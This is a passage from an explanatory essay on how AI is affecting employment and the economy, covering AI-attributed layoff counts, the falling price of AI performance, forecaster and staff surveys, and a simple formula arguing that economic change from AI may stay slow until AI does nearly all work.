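The count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. As Lichtenberg points out, it misses jobs that companies stop filling. It may also include cuts that had little to do with AI. The economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that some technology companies had hired too many people around the pandemic and were using AI as an excuse. The monthly numbers also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

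Goldman expects more displacement after 2027. Its economists argue in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that automation eliminates few jobs in a healthy economy and many more in a downturn. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. If AI follows this pattern, few layoffs in a good year are only weak evidence that AI can't replace workers. Nobody can test this explanation until there is a recession.

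### What falling prices change

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

By one comparison, the price of AI that reaches a given score has fallen 54 times as fast as the price of electricity did in the century before 1973. Electricity's price halved about every 15 years, while the AI price halves about every three months. The AI price has also fallen six times as fast as the price of compute, so cheaper hardware accounts for only about a sixth of the decline on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from better methods, more efficient use of chips and smaller profit margins.

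Lower prices matter most where the AI itself is the main expense. If an agent needs $1,000 of computing to complete a task today, the same result would cost $77 after a year at this rate and $6 after two. Work that is too expensive to automate when a model can first do it can soon become cheap enough.

Falling AI prices matter less where people have to check the results. In the freelance example, a 13-fold fall would cut the AI's cost from $20 to about $1.50, but the total would fall only from $80 to $61.50. A reader commenting on the article calls the remaining cost the price of trust and predicts that it will fall much more slowly. Where a program can check the results, low prices can make up for unreliability by allowing more attempts. An agent that succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

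Another reader objects that AI companies lose money, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. Subsidies could explain only part of the drop in prices. Even if companies had gone from charging the full cost to a tenth of it over three years, the cost would still have fallen about sixfold a year.

### What forecasters expect

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

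The word "every" makes this a demanding milestone. An AI that beat top professionals in 95 percent of those occupations would not meet it, but would still change the economy enormously. However, the dates leave out the chance that the milestone is reached after 2100 or never.

In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026, 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about what would come next. Anthropic's staff see more of the research, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to work there.

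Someone could agree with Anthropic's staff and still answer 2050 to the Institute's question without contradiction, because a great discovery requires exceptional ability in only one field. The staff's answer is also less bold than it may sound, since Carollo and colleagues already list the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research.

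Both questions are about ability, so neither forecast gives a date for the economic effects. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of American workers over the whole transition. Amodei predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, but by late 2026 there was little sign of unemployment rising toward that range.

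### Why the change could stay slow

Even very capable AI might transform the economy slowly, because the work it can't do would hold back the rest. If AI does a share s of all work at no cost, and the people it replaces become equally productive in the remaining work, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

If AI did half of all work for free, output would only double. Something similar can happen within a job. Mihov told Feng that hospitals need more radiologists now that AI can read scans, because each radiologist can handle more scans. Narayanan expects checking and supervision to take up a growing part of knowledge work. The political writer Richard Hanania says managers may also keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output, such as having someone to share the blame when things go wrong.

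Furman's forecast is consistent with this. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Compared with growth of 1.5 percent, output per hour after 20 years would be 22 percent higher under his forecast and five times as high with 10 percent growth. In the formula, the 22 percent gain corresponds to AI doing about 18 percent of all work for free.

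But the same formula gives a reason to expect large effects later. Output rises tenfold when AI does 90 percent of all work, and a hundredfold when it does 99 percent. Most of the gain comes at the end, so the economy could look fairly ordinary until AI was doing nearly all work. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

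The case for slow change explains the data of 2026 well. It is much less secure as a forecast for the next several decades, because it assumes that AI will remain unable to do a substantial share of people's work. Models' poor results at designing evaluations and doing ordinary office work support that assumption for now, but results on the Remote Labor Index show how much AI's abilities can change in a year.

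### If AI can do the work before firms adapt

The lag could be much shorter than it was for electricity if firms don't have to reorganise. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's systems, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. An AI that could do a remote employee's whole job would need even less preparation, because a company could give it an email account and instructions, as it would a new contractor. If established firms were slow to adopt AI, new ones built around it could take their customers.

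Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he says he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of the council's work. He treats whether AI should replace the staff as a separate question. But if he is right about the work, an office like this could shrink simply by hiring fewer people.

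The step from helping employees to replacing whole teams might also be short. Planned Obsolescence suggests that most very long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. Once AI agents can reliably do 80 hours of work, some might manage the others and keep large projects going. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

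Some delays would remain because laws require licensed people to do certain work, customers may want a person to be responsible, and chatbots can't do physical work such as repairing a roof. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages.

If AI did all of that work for free, the formula implies that output would rise by about 85 percent. This estimate is generous, because many office workers would need retraining before they could do anything else as productively. Spread over 30 years, the rise would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth, which governments and workers could probably adjust to. Over five years it would add about 13 points, and no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast for long. If the change came that quickly, slow diffusion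 would no longer be a reason to think the AI transition had barely begun, and how much change still lay ahead would depend almost entirely on how much the models improved.
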